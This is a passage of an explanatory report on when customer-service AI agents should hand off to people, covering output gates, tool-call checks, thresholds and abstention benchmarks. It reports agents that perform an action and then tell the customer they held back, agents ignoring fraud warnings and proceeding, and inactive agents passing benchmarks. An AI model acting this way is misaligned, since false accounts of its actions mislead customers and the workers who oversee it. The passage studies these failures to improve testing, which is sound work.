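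The gate did worst on contradictory sources, where it let through seven of ten answers from each of the two stronger models. In these answers, each model had picked one source and repeated it consistently. Even the lowest scores reported for them, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give a deficit of 0.54, just under the limit. Similarly, if one shop help page gives marketplace buyers 30 days and another gives them 60, three replies of "30 days" would pass. Hintsanen suggests a separate check for contradictions in the sources.

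A second test used 100 general-knowledge questions with no supplied text, and counted any answer as an error. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. The gate stopped 98 to 100 answers from every model. So a gate can stop a model that ignores its instructions, but this test could not show whether the gate can tell good answers from bad ones, because every question required abstention and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

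The gate's design also made blocking likely. Without a supplied text, C is always zero, so a reply passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35. A shop could get much the same effect from a rule that the agent may not answer when the search finds no article. That rule needs no extra model calls, compared with about 22 per question for the combined system.

### Checks before a tool runs

The company needs a check between the model's request to use a tool and the software that executes it, because a gate on the reply does not stop the agent from starting a return by mistake. The return tool could require an order number, an item, a purchase date within the return period and the shop itself as the seller. If any of these is missing or wrong, the software refuses the call and either hands off the case or has the agent ask for the detail.

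Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue for putting such checks outside the prompt because a user's message or a tool's output can make a model ignore its instructions. They tested the idea in 144 simulated scenarios about personnel records and server administration. The agent was supposed to stop or flag a problem in 120 of them. In the other 24, the user had already approved the action.

Their system makes three checks. The first looks for missing fields, and the second uses a separate model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the user approved the action. The third runs after the tool has run and checks the system's records up to five times to see whether the action worked. The table compares this system with a prompt that asked the agent not to guess unclear details and to confirm sensitive operations with the user.

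| Model | Hazards stopped or flagged, prompt only | With checks | Approved actions completed, prompt only | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 90.0% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.5% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 90.0% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

With the same cautious prompt, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 approved actions and GPT-5.4-mini completed 19. A company that relies on a prompt therefore has to test both kinds of error on its own model.

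The gain in completed actions is hard to attribute to the checks, because the prompt used with them included an extra instruction not to ask for confirmation again once the user had approved. That instruction alone might have fixed much of GPT-4o's problem. There were also only 24 approved scenarios, and they probably represent just four distinct situations, because the researchers wrote five paraphrases of each original case.

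The hazard figures also need careful reading. In 24 of the 120 cases, the danger was that the agent would report success without verifying it. The third check can flag this only after the tool has run, so a shop could not use it to prevent a wrong refund. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining 9% to 12.5% of hazards to agents that stopped on their own without calling a tool, so these were not necessarily harmful actions that the checks missed.

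Checks on tool calls also miss false statements, because a reply such as "No, returns close after 30 days" calls no tool. Air Canada's chatbot caused the airline's loss with text alone. An agent that both answers questions and changes orders needs checks on its replies as well as its tool calls.

### Counters and second checks

Some handoffs should depend on the conversation so far. If the agent has already asked two questions about the blender and still cannot identify the order, a third is likely to annoy the customer more than it helps. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* uses code to count clarifications and requests for a person, and the counts reset when the subject changes. A shop could allow two clarifying questions per subject and transfer the case if the agent would need a third.

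In the same system, a single keyword does not trigger a transfer. This avoids needless handoffs when a customer types "agent" while asking about an estate agent's delivery address, but it can also delay someone who plainly wants a person. Where the law gives customers a right to a human, as in Spain, a clear request has to override this rule. Other systems, such as Alibaba's, also react to the customer's mood.

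A company can also reserve its more expensive checks for difficult cases. Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) tested this on simulated retail and airline customers in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* After each customer message, the agent's own model labels the conversation simple or complex. A request such as "exchange it if you have the blue one, otherwise refund me" is complex because the agent must keep track of the second option until it finds out whether the first is possible. Once a conversation is labeled complex, it keeps that label, and the model must re-examine every cancellation, refund or other change before making it.

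Chen and colleagues call this escalation, but the same model does the second check and no human takes over. They ran each of 114 retail tasks four times and counted a task as passed if at least three runs succeeded. Before testing the new system, they identified 61 tasks with conflicting or interdependent requests.

| Agent and simulated customer | Conflict tasks passed (of 61), before and after | Other tasks passed (of 53), before and after |
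|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, with Gemini 2.5 | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 |
| ChatGPT 5.5, with Gemini 2.5 | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 |
| Gemini 3.5, with Gemini 3.5 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 |

Results on the conflict tasks improved in all three settings, as did the airline results. But with ChatGPT 5.5, passes on the 53 non-conflict tasks fell by 12 (middle row), more than any of the gains. Chen and colleagues report that only conflict tasks entered the stricter workflow, so the others should have run as before. Either results vary a lot between runs or the new system had an effect that the routing does not explain.

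In the first setting, 21 tasks entered the stricter workflow at least once, but in only 29 of their 84 runs, so some of the improvement may be chance. In the eight tasks that went from failing to passing after entering it, the average conversation took 74 seconds instead of 36.

The router may be the most useful part for a shop. It could send complex requests to a worker for approval instead of back to the same model, which may repeat its mistake. The router should run after every message, as it does here, because most of the retail conflicts became visible only after the agent had looked up an order or the customer had changed the request.

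### A threshold that the company can move

Once a model is trained to abstain, its level of caution is hard to change. Alternatively, the model can always draft an answer, and a separate program can withhold drafts with low confidence. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

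A fair comparison requires equal coverage, meaning that both systems answer the same share of questions. Suppose one system answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted the outside threshold until both systems had the same coverage.

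On that basis, models trained with TruthRL made fewer errors than the original models with an outside threshold. But they were hardly better at choosing which questions to abstain on. The original model had answered about 84% of these questions wrongly, the same share as for an outside threshold based on semantic entropy. The trained models made fewer errors because they had also learned to answer more accurately.

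Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and added the outside threshold afterwards. When a probe on the model's internal activity supplied the confidence score, 26.0% of the answers sent were wrong, compared with 27.4% for TruthRL at the same coverage. With semantic entropy, which needs no access to the model's internals, the advantage was only 0.2 points. The probe's average gain came from the one reasoning model, which improved by about 5 points, while the other two models did slightly worse than with TruthRL.

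The stronger argument for the outside threshold is that it gives more control to the company, which can change it at any time, for example when the queue grows. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining required a new training run each time and moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. An outside threshold also does not depend on the model obeying a number in its prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) examines whether open models do so.

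None of these tests used retrieval, tools or customers. A 26% error rate would also be far too high for a shop where a mistake costs ten times as much as a handoff.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold from past cases so that, under one main assumption, the error rate on new cases stays below a chosen limit. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses a version called conformal risk control for models that write out their reasoning. In its usual form for this kind of error, the company picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

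(wrong answers sent + 1) / (number of past cases + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the highest acceptable rate of wrong answers across all cases, including those the agent hands off. In this example, the shop sets α at 5% and uses the 1,000 past cases from the earlier explanation of confidence scores. If the agent answers only the 400 cases in the highest confidence group, it sends 28 wrong answers, and the formula gives 29/1,001, or 2.9%. Adding the next group raises the wrong answers to 103 and the result to 10.4%, so the shop should let the agent answer only the highest group.

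The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of all customers will get a wrong answer. The rate among customers who get an answer can be higher, and in these past cases it is 28 in 400, or 7%. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) targets the probability that an answer is correct when the system gives one, which is closer to what a customer reading the reply would want to know. Neither limit accounts for the cost of a handoff, and an agent that never answers would meet the first limit because it gives no wrong answers.

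Both methods assume exchangeability, meaning that the past cases and the new one would be equally likely in any order. If the shop changes its return period but doesn't update its help article, the assumption fails because the new cases contain an error that the past ones did not, and the calculation would not reveal the failure.

The guarantee also applies only to the average across all questions. The shop would meet its overall 5% limit even though 15% of the marketplace answers in the highest confidence group were wrong. If marketplace errors matter more, the shop needs a separate threshold for marketplace questions and enough checked marketplace cases to set it.

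### How far a company should rely on outside checks

The main argument for outside checks is that they are predictable. A rule that checks whether an article applies to the seller on an order gives the same result every time, and a company can test it before launch. Checks that use a language model are less predictable and harder to test, so it makes sense to use ordinary code to check facts such as dates, sellers and price limits.

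Outside checks are also easier to audit, because the software can record which condition failed. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's system, the checks are designed to identify the missing condition whenever they force a stop. But an agent that stops by itself may leave no such record, so the company still has to review conversations that ended without an answer or a transfer.

The third advantage is that a company can adjust a rule or threshold without retraining the model. But moving a threshold reduces wrong answers only by increasing handoffs, or the reverse. Reducing both requires a more accurate score or better help articles.

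Outside checks can cause needless handoffs. A rule that transfers every question mentioning a marketplace seller would also transfer a customer who only wants the seller's name. Limiting the rule to questions about return terms would prevent that transfer, and checking a sample of transferred cases would help find others the agent could have completed. Removing the rule altogether would bring back the wrong answers about returns.

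Rules also miss unforeseen situations. If the shop starts selling refurbished blenders with a 14-day return period, a list of forbidden topics will not mention them, and the agent will apply the 30-day article. The shop would be safer listing the products that each article covers and having the agent hand off everything else. The new product will then cause needless handoffs at first, but workers will notice those in their queue, whereas a customer who gets a wrong answer may never complain.

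A threshold can become wrong when the questions or the facts change, which is the hardest objection to answer. When a shop changes its own policy, it can hand off the affected questions until workers have checked enough new drafts to set a new threshold. But the shop won't know to do this if a marketplace seller changes its terms without notice. To find the resulting errors, workers have to keep taking a random sample of the answers that passed every test and comparing it with the seller's current terms, not just the shop's help page.

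## Testing whether an agent stops when it should

A company can find many of an agent's errors before launch by running it on test cases that people have already marked as ones it should finish or hand off. Checking a random sample of live answers finds errors only after customers have received them.

The test needs both cases the agent should complete and cases it should hand off, with a separate score for each. Otherwise, a useless agent can score well. If 95% of a shop's questions are ones its agent should complete, an agent that answers everything makes the right choice 95% of the time. An agent that hands off everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only cases that need a handoff.

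### Missed and needless handoffs

The two basic measures are:

missed-handoff rate = missed handoffs / cases that needed a handoff

needless-handoff rate = needless handoffs / cases the agent should have completed

An agent that always answers has a missed-handoff rate of 100% and an unnecessary-handoff rate of 0%. These rates are reversed for an agent that always hands off. Many papers instead report recall, the share of needed handoffs that the agent made, and precision, the share of its handoffs that were needed. Recall is 100% minus the missed-handoff rate, but precision also depends on the share of cases that need a handoff.

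| | Balanced test | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that need a handoff | 100 | 50 |
| Cases the agent should complete | 100 | 950 |
| Needed handoffs made | 80 | 40 |
| Needless handoffs made | 10 | 95 |
| Missed-handoff rate | 20% | 20% |
| Needless-handoff rate | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 89% | 30% |

The agent behaves the same way in both columns, but its precision drops from 89% to 30% because few ordinary cases need a handoff. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of cases that need a handoff. The shop can measure the two error rates on a balanced test, then use them to estimate how many handoffs its workers will receive in an ordinary week, which is 135 in this example.

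*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, applies precision and recall to the questions that coding agents ask. Each task hides blockers, such as missing or contradictory information, which the agent discovers only as it works. The score, Ask-F1, combines the precision P of the agent's questions with its recall R of the blockers:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a task has three blockers and each takes one question to resolve. An agent that asks ten questions and resolves all three has a precision of 0.3, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.46, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. When the researchers rewarded a model with 32 billion parameters for a version of this score, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in areas outside its training. All of this concerns coding, but a shop could score clarifying questions the same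 way.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of question answering, combined 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, missing context or no known answer. Some of the unanswerable questions were mathematics or science problems with everything deleted except the final question. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from.

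Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measured recall, which a model can maximise by always abstaining. They also measured precision and found it generally high, so the models did not get their scores by always abstaining. A bigger weakness is the judge, a small language model that agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The definition of abstention also includes answers with caveats, so a hedged guess about a return period could count as a success.

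### Pairs of nearly identical cases

An agent can do well on a mixed set of cases for the wrong reason. If every case that needs a handoff mentions a marketplace seller and no other case does, the agent can pass by handing off whenever it sees the word "marketplace". A paired test prevents this by using two nearly identical cases, one where the agent should act and one where it should stop. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both right.

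An agent's separate scores on should-act and should-abstain cases do not determine its paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gets both cases right. Suppose it is right on 90% of the should-act cases and 60% of the should-abstain cases. It can get at most 60% of the pairs right, because it fails the should-abstain case in the other 40%. It must get at least 50% right, because its failures can affect at most 10% + 40% = 50% of the pairs. If success on one case in a pair were unrelated to success on the other, it would get 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the pairs right.

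An agent that ignores the case and stops at random with probability q passes the should-abstain side with probability q and the should-act side with probability 1 − q at most. Its expected paired accuracy is therefore no higher than:

q × (1 − q)

This expression peaks at 25%, when q is one half. The agents that always act or always stop score zero.

For the blender, a shop could start with four pairs.

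| What changes | Customer's request | Agent should complete the case | Agent should hand off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller | Return a blender bought 20 days ago | The shop sold it | A marketplace seller sold it and the help pages do not cover such sellers |
| The help page | Find out whether a 40-day-old marketplace blender can go back | A current page gives this seller's terms | No page gives them |
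| The authority needed | Help with a 40-day-old blender from the shop | The customer asks when the return period ended | The customer asks for an exception |
| The tool | Return a blender bought from the shop 20 days ago | The return tool works | The return tool gives an error every time |

In the first pair, the agent passes the left-hand case if the log contains a return for the correct order and no transfer. It passes the right-hand case if the log contains a transfer and no return, and the reply does not promise that the seller will accept the blender. An agent that transfers everything from the marketplace would pass the first pair but fail the second.

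If a customer asks about a blender and the account shows two, the agent should ask which one the customer means instead of handing off. The test needs a separate label for such cases, because otherwise an agent that transfers the customer would score as well as one that asks. The shop can also build pairs of test cases around a threshold stated in the prompt or a customer who keeps insisting, but these test whether the agent follows a policy as well as whether it notices that it lacks information.

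### AgentAbstain

*AgentAbstain* tests agents that use tools on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks run in 42 simulated computer environments, including ones for flight bookings, shop orders and file management. Software generated the environments and tasks from instructions in eight earlier benchmarks. Three of the researchers each checked 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed.

A single change to the instruction, the data or the tools gives the agent a reason to stop, and the benchmark groups these reasons into eight scenarios. The table illustrates them with examples from a shop, and its last column gives the average paired accuracy of the 17 models tested.

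| Scenario | Example in a shop | Average paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | The customer writes "return my blender" and has bought two | 51% |
| Ambiguous instruction | "Sort out my order" could mean changing it or cancelling it | 39% |
| Contradictory instructions | "Deliver it by Friday, but no earlier than Saturday" | 33% |
| High-stakes request without a good reason | "Cancel every order on our company account" | 36% |
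| No suitable tool | The agent has no tool for marketplace returns | 67% |
| Failed tool | The only return tool gives an error every time | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | Two help pages give different return periods | 28% |
| Risk found along the way | The order record carries a fraud warning | 55% |

Agents did best when they lacked a tool and worst when sources conflicted. The second result is a concern for a shop with outdated help pages, because an old page can contradict a new one.

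In 131 pairs, the agent has to change something, such as a booking. A program checks the log of tool calls for the actions that matter, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's replies) checks the agent's final message. The agent passes only if both checks give the right result. In the other 132 pairs, the agent has to report information, and the result depends only on the LLM judge.

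These are the results, averaged over the eight scenarios.

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1% | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 65.6% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 69.8% | 49.6% |
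| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| GLM-5 | 82.5% | 61.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78.3% | 59.5% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 63.1% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 83.8% | 50.1% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.4% | 52.1% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 52.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |

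On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have stopped. The best model's paired accuracy was 59.5%, far above the 25% limit for random stopping, but the model still got at least one side wrong in about two in five pairs. The top two models are effectively tied, because Claude Opus passed 36 pairs that Gemini failed and failed 35 that Gemini passed.

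A model's ability to do a task barely predicted whether it would stop in the matching case. If the two were unrelated, Gemini 3.1 Pro would succeed at both 0.905 × 0.654 = 59.2% of the time, almost exactly its actual result. A company therefore can't infer from a high task-completion score that a model will also hand off well.

A model can fail to stop because it cannot tell the two versions apart, or because it leans towards acting even when it can. The researchers separated these causes with a measure of discrimination:

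d′ = z(share of should-abstain tasks on which it abstains) − z(share of should-act tasks on which it abstains)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, and a higher d′ means the model tells the cases apart better. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have nearly the same d′, 1.78 and 1.73, but Claude Opus abstains much more readily. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, d′ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), but the model became more likely to act. After an upgrade like this, a shop's agent would complete more cases but also miss more handoffs.

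The results depend on more than the model, so 59.5% is not the upper limit. When the researchers added a strict instruction to check each request and stop if a check failed, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. However, it also abstained on 11.5% of the tasks it should have done, up from 5.4%. The researchers knew all eight scenarios when they wrote the instruction, so a shop's own wording may help less. Running Claude Opus 4.7 in different agent software raised its correct abstentions from 79.0% to 92.2% but lowered its correct actions from 76.1% to 69.5%. A shop therefore has to test the complete agent it plans to use.

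*AgentAbstain* has no results for later models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tests agents in general, rather than customer-service agents specifically. Each task is a single instruction with no reply from a customer. The agent can pass by declining or asking a question, so the scores do not show whether the case would reach a human worker.

### Acting first and claiming restraint afterwards

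The log and the final reply together give four possible outcomes when an agent should abstain.

| Outcome | Agent takes the action? | Reply shows that it stopped? | Share of should-abstain runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful abstention | No | Yes | 59.9% |
| Implicit abstention | No | No | 17.8% |
| No abstention | Yes | No | 19.7% |
| Post-hoc abstention | Yes | Yes | 2.6% |

For information tasks there is no required action to check, so only the judge separates success from failure.

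Post-hoc abstention means the agent performs the action and then says it held back. A shop's agent might start a return with the marketplace seller, then tell the customer that it has not started one and that a colleague will look into the case. The colleague would read the conversation and reasonably assume that no return had been started. Post-hoc abstention was rare overall, with 115 runs across all models, but GPT-5.1 did it in 10.1% of the should-abstain runs that involved actions and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%.

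A judge that reads only the reply would pass these runs. The log check caught 98 of the 115, and the other 17 passed because they were information tasks, which only the judge grades. A shop should therefore check the log for forbidden actions even when the customer has only asked a question.

Checking only the final state of the system is not enough either. In one task, three models requested a $5,000,000 bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account did not have enough money. The balance was unchanged even though the agents had not stopped when they should have.

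Implicit abstention is safer, but the agent gives no sign that it has stopped. If the researchers had counted these silent stops as successes, the best paired accuracy would have been 74.7%. For a shop, they are failures because the customer keeps waiting and no worker has the case.

The researchers also checked whether the agents had encountered the reason to stop before they failed. They looked at the three scenarios in which the reason appears only while the agent works: failed tools, conflicting evidence and newly discovered risks. The agents succeeded in 62.6% of these 1,637 runs. In 74% of the failures, the reason to stop had already appeared in a tool result, and the agent carried on anyway. In 23%, it never appeared, usually because the agent had not looked far enough, and in 3%, the agent acted before it could have seen the reason.

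*AgentAbstain* describes this as mostly a failure to comply rather than a failure of awareness. That goes further than the evidence, because a model can receive a warning without recognising its importance. For two of the three scenarios, the researchers also relied on another language model to find where the warning appeared. The result is still useful to a company. In most of these failures, better search would not have helped, but a program that checks the order record for a fraud warning could have stopped the agent.

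### Simulated customers

A service agent usually learns what a customer wants over several messages, so testing it with a single instruction is unrealistic. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to play the customer and another to act as the agent of a shop or an airline. The customer model gets a description of what the customer wants, and the agent gets the company's rules and tools for changing orders or bookings. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. *Counsel* (2026), a set of graded agent runs, describes a second check of whether the agent gave the customer required information, such as a price.

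*τ-bench* also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of k separate runs. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each run has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

The database comparison detects some handoff errors. An agent fails if it transfers a customer whose order it should have changed, because the order stays as it was. It also fails if it grants a refund that the rules forbid, because the database is then wrong. But a transfer by itself does not change an order or a booking. When the correct result is an unchanged database and the test requires no particular text, an agent passes whether it refuses the request, transfers the customer or ends the conversation without saying anything.

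*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. In one of these tasks, the agent is supposed to look up a ticket, find that it is non-refundable and deny the refund, but ending the conversation immediately leaves the database in the same state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) supports this finding, since it also describes success as a match between the final database and the expected one. Repeated runs do not expose the idle agent, because it passes the same tasks every time.

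Rewarding inaction can distort other benchmarks too. In *WorkBench* (2024), a test of office tasks, 122 of 690 tasks require no action. One agent got 77% of these right and 2% of the rest, so about nine in ten of its successes were on tasks that required no action. Pairing each no-action task with one that requires an action would remove this advantage.

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the tests to Japanese, reports two further problems. About 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards, but the simulated customer's instructions do not say which one to use, so the agent can match the answer key only by chance. Asking would not help, because the simulated customer does not know either.

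The other problem was that the software treated empty replies and faulty tool requests as technical errors, tried again up to three times and then left the run out of the score. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended half of its 150 airline runs with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. The strongest models' scores changed little, but a shop that discards runs with technical errors could hide every conversation in which its agent stopped.

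Newer models complete most of these tasks. On the corrected Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7% for the airline, 84.5% for the shop and 99.4% for a phone company's technical support, where the simulated customer also has tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.7%, 83.0% and 90.9%. These scores show considerable progress at completing service tasks within a company's rules, but they do not include separate rates for missed and needless handoffs.

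At this level, errors by the simulated customer begin to matter. Yano and colleagues had a language model assign a cause to each failed run. For GLM-5.2 on the shop tasks, the labelling model attributed 23 failures to the agent and 36 to the simulated customer. A company that doesn't read the failed conversations could spend time fixing an agent that had done nothing wrong.

*τ²-bench*, a later version of *τ-bench*, has another check that compares the agent's tool calls with a prescribed list. Purwar and Choudhary (2026) describe errors in this check in *MM-tau-p²*. An agent that calculates "2+1" fails if the list has "1+2". An agent also fails if it skips a listed lookup that became unnecessary because the customer changed their mind early. If the list includes a transfer, this check would detect that the agent didn't make it, which the database comparison cannot do. But requiring a strict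 match on every call will also fail agents that reach the right handoff by a different route.

Their own test adds speech and customers with different levels of knowledge. It measures the precision and recall of clarifying questions. Agents almost always asked when they needed to, but they also asked many unnecessary questions. The prompts discourage early escalation in favor of further reasonable steps. That may suit a test of problem solving, but it makes the results a poor guide to how readily an agent would hand off under a shop's own instructions.

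By design, these tests include few cases where the information an agent needs is unavailable. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a successor in which agents have to build a customer-facing agent, every policy fact is in the supplied materials or known to the simulated client. The researchers say that real companies have undocumented and contradictory requirements, and that their test does not measure whether an agent notices them. A shop has to add cases with missing information itself, for example by removing the page with the seller's terms from a task the agent can already complete.

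### A bank's test with scores above 90%

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from the bank NatWest. The bank's agent talks with customers about suspicious payments and sorts each case into fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. A separate language model checks the chat for reasons to leave it, such as a customer wanting to end it or showing signs of vulnerability, and directs the customer to a more suitable route, for example a specialist team's phone line. This model's precision and recall were both above 90% across the main handoff scenarios.

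This is consistent with *AgentAbstain*, because the tasks in the two tests were different. NatWest's researchers measured handoffs with trigger phrases, so the model could find the reason for the handoff in the customer's own words, such as "I want to stop this chat". The customer with the marketplace blender says nothing unusual, so the agent can discover the problem only by comparing the order with the help page. The bank also used a model whose only job was to decide when to hand off, whereas the agents in *AgentAbstain* had to notice the problem while they completed a task.

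The bank's recall figure covers only the triggers that its researchers chose to test. It would not count a customer in distress who uses none of those phrases. The precision depends on the share of test messages that need a handoff, which the paper does not give. If the model catches 90% of needed handoffs and wrongly diverts 10% of other customers, its precision is 90% when half the conversations need a handoff, but only 32% when one in 20 does.

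A different part of the evaluation used about 3,000 simulated customers, based on phone transcripts, to measure whether the agent chose the right category. The best model improved accuracy by 30.6% over the bank's older phone menu. This result measures how well the agent sorts cases, so it does not support the handoff figures.

The results support using a separate model to detect explicit requests for a person and recognisable signs of distress. They provide little evidence about whether an agent would stop because its own information was incomplete. A shop could test both and report the results separately, since a combined score could rise just because the test included more customers who asked for a person.

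### Who decides whether a handoff was needed

A program can check the log to see whether the agent called the transfer tool. A person or an LLM judge is usually needed to check whether the reply tells the customer what will happen. The hardest thing to grade is whether the handoff was necessary, because that depends on the company's rules and costs, and a judge that does not know the costs has to guess.

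It is therefore better for people to decide the correct outcome before the test than for a judge to decide it afterwards, though people may still disagree. The three researchers who checked *AgentAbstain* judged, among other things, whether each should-abstain task contained a real reason to pause. After several rounds of discussing the criteria, they were unanimous on the quality of 89 of 100 pairs. They agreed somewhat less often on ambiguous instructions than on clearer cases. A shop should settle such disagreements in its written policy or leave those cases out of the test, because an agent cannot be right about a case its own supervisors disagree on.

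LLM judges can accurately assess the narrower question of whether a reply amounts to abstention. GPT-5.4, the judge in *AgentAbstain*, disagreed with the majority of human raters on only 4 of 200 replies, and on 2 of 80 in a second check by people outside the research team. Its prompt included whether the agent was supposed to act or abstain, which might have influenced borderline verdicts. Two LLM judges from other developers agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92% to 97% of replies.

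Judges do less well when a decision depends on a whole conversation. Mazza and Levi include an escalation task with 371 dialogues, in which the judge must combine evidence from several messages to apply the policy. Across their tasks, reasoning models given the whole policy reversed a substantial share of their verdicts when rerun. The verdicts became far more stable when Mazza and Levi split each policy into simple questions for a small model and combined the answers with ordinary code. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, for example if a program accepts an empty promise of human contact every time.

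Judges are also less reliable at rating customers' feelings. In the bank's evaluation, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts on 79% to 92% of yes-or-no ratings for criteria such as factual accuracy and compliance. For empathy and frustration, agreement was only about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. If a shop wants its agent to hand off frustrated customers, people should label those test cases.

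### Running the same case again

A language model can respond differently to the same case, so one success does not show that the agent will succeed next time. *AgentAbstain* ran the whole test three times with two models. GPT-5.5's paired accuracy stayed between 52.6% and 55.1%, but its results on some pairs changed between runs. Of the 251 pairs with usable results in every run, it passed 113 (45%) all three times, failed 88 all three times, and passed the other 50 in only one or two runs.

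Results varied more between runs on tasks where the agent should abstain than on tasks where it should act. GPT-5.5's result changed on 16.2% of the should-abstain tasks and 9.6% of the should-act tasks. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 37.3% and 23.2%, even though the researchers had set its temperature to zero. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's word choices, but a shop can't assume that setting it to zero will make its agent's handoffs consistent.

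The shop should run every pair several times and report how many pairs the agent passed on every run. If the shop cannot reverse a refund, even one failure in ten runs is a reason to add a check before the refund tool. For a question about whether the jug is dishwasher-safe, the average result may be enough.

Running the same cases again does not replace adding new ones. With 263 pairs, the uncertainty in *AgentAbstain*'s paired accuracy is about 5.5 percentage points either way, so a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better. A shop with 50 pairs and a score near 50% would have an uncertainty of about 14 points either way, however many times it ran them. Fifty pairs are enough to identify an agent that rarely hands off, but not to tell whether a small prompt change has improved it.

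## Whether agents follow the abstention policy they are given

Suppose a shop tells its agent to hand off whenever it is less than 90% sure, and the share of cases it hands off rises from 5% to 40%. This rise does not show that the agent follows the rule, because it could also occur if the mention of handing off made the agent more cautious in general and the 90% figure had no effect.

An agent's behaviour can depart from the general rules that the model's developer publishes, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, or from the instructions that the deploying company writes into the prompt. It can also differ from what the agent says about itself, for example when it tells a customer that it has passed on the case or tells a worker why it stopped.

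### Developers' published rules

Kalai and colleagues summarise OpenAI's rule as a ranking in which a correct answer is best, no answer comes second and a wrong answer is worst. They call this ranking vague. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and no answer *a* points, the model should answer when its probability of being right is above *a*. The ranking requires only that *a* lies between 0 and 1, so a model that answers at 5% confidence follows it as well as one that answers only at 95%. A shop therefore cannot tell from this rule whether its agent will send the 30-day reply about the marketplace blender.

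The ranking does imply that a model should not give answers that are almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions without telling them how wrong answers would affect their scores. They report each model's share of correct answers, and that share minus its share of wrong answers. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the share of wrong answers, and the models left the remaining questions unanswered. The last two columns of the table show the results when each model answered every question twice, compared its two replies and abstained if they disagreed.

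| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with comparison | Wrong, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

These figures come from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or two. When GPT-5 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about six times in seven. That fits poorly with OpenAI's ranking, but it does not prove a violation. GPT-5 may have had high confidence in many of its wrong answers. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues write that GPT-5 still hallucinates, though significantly less than before.

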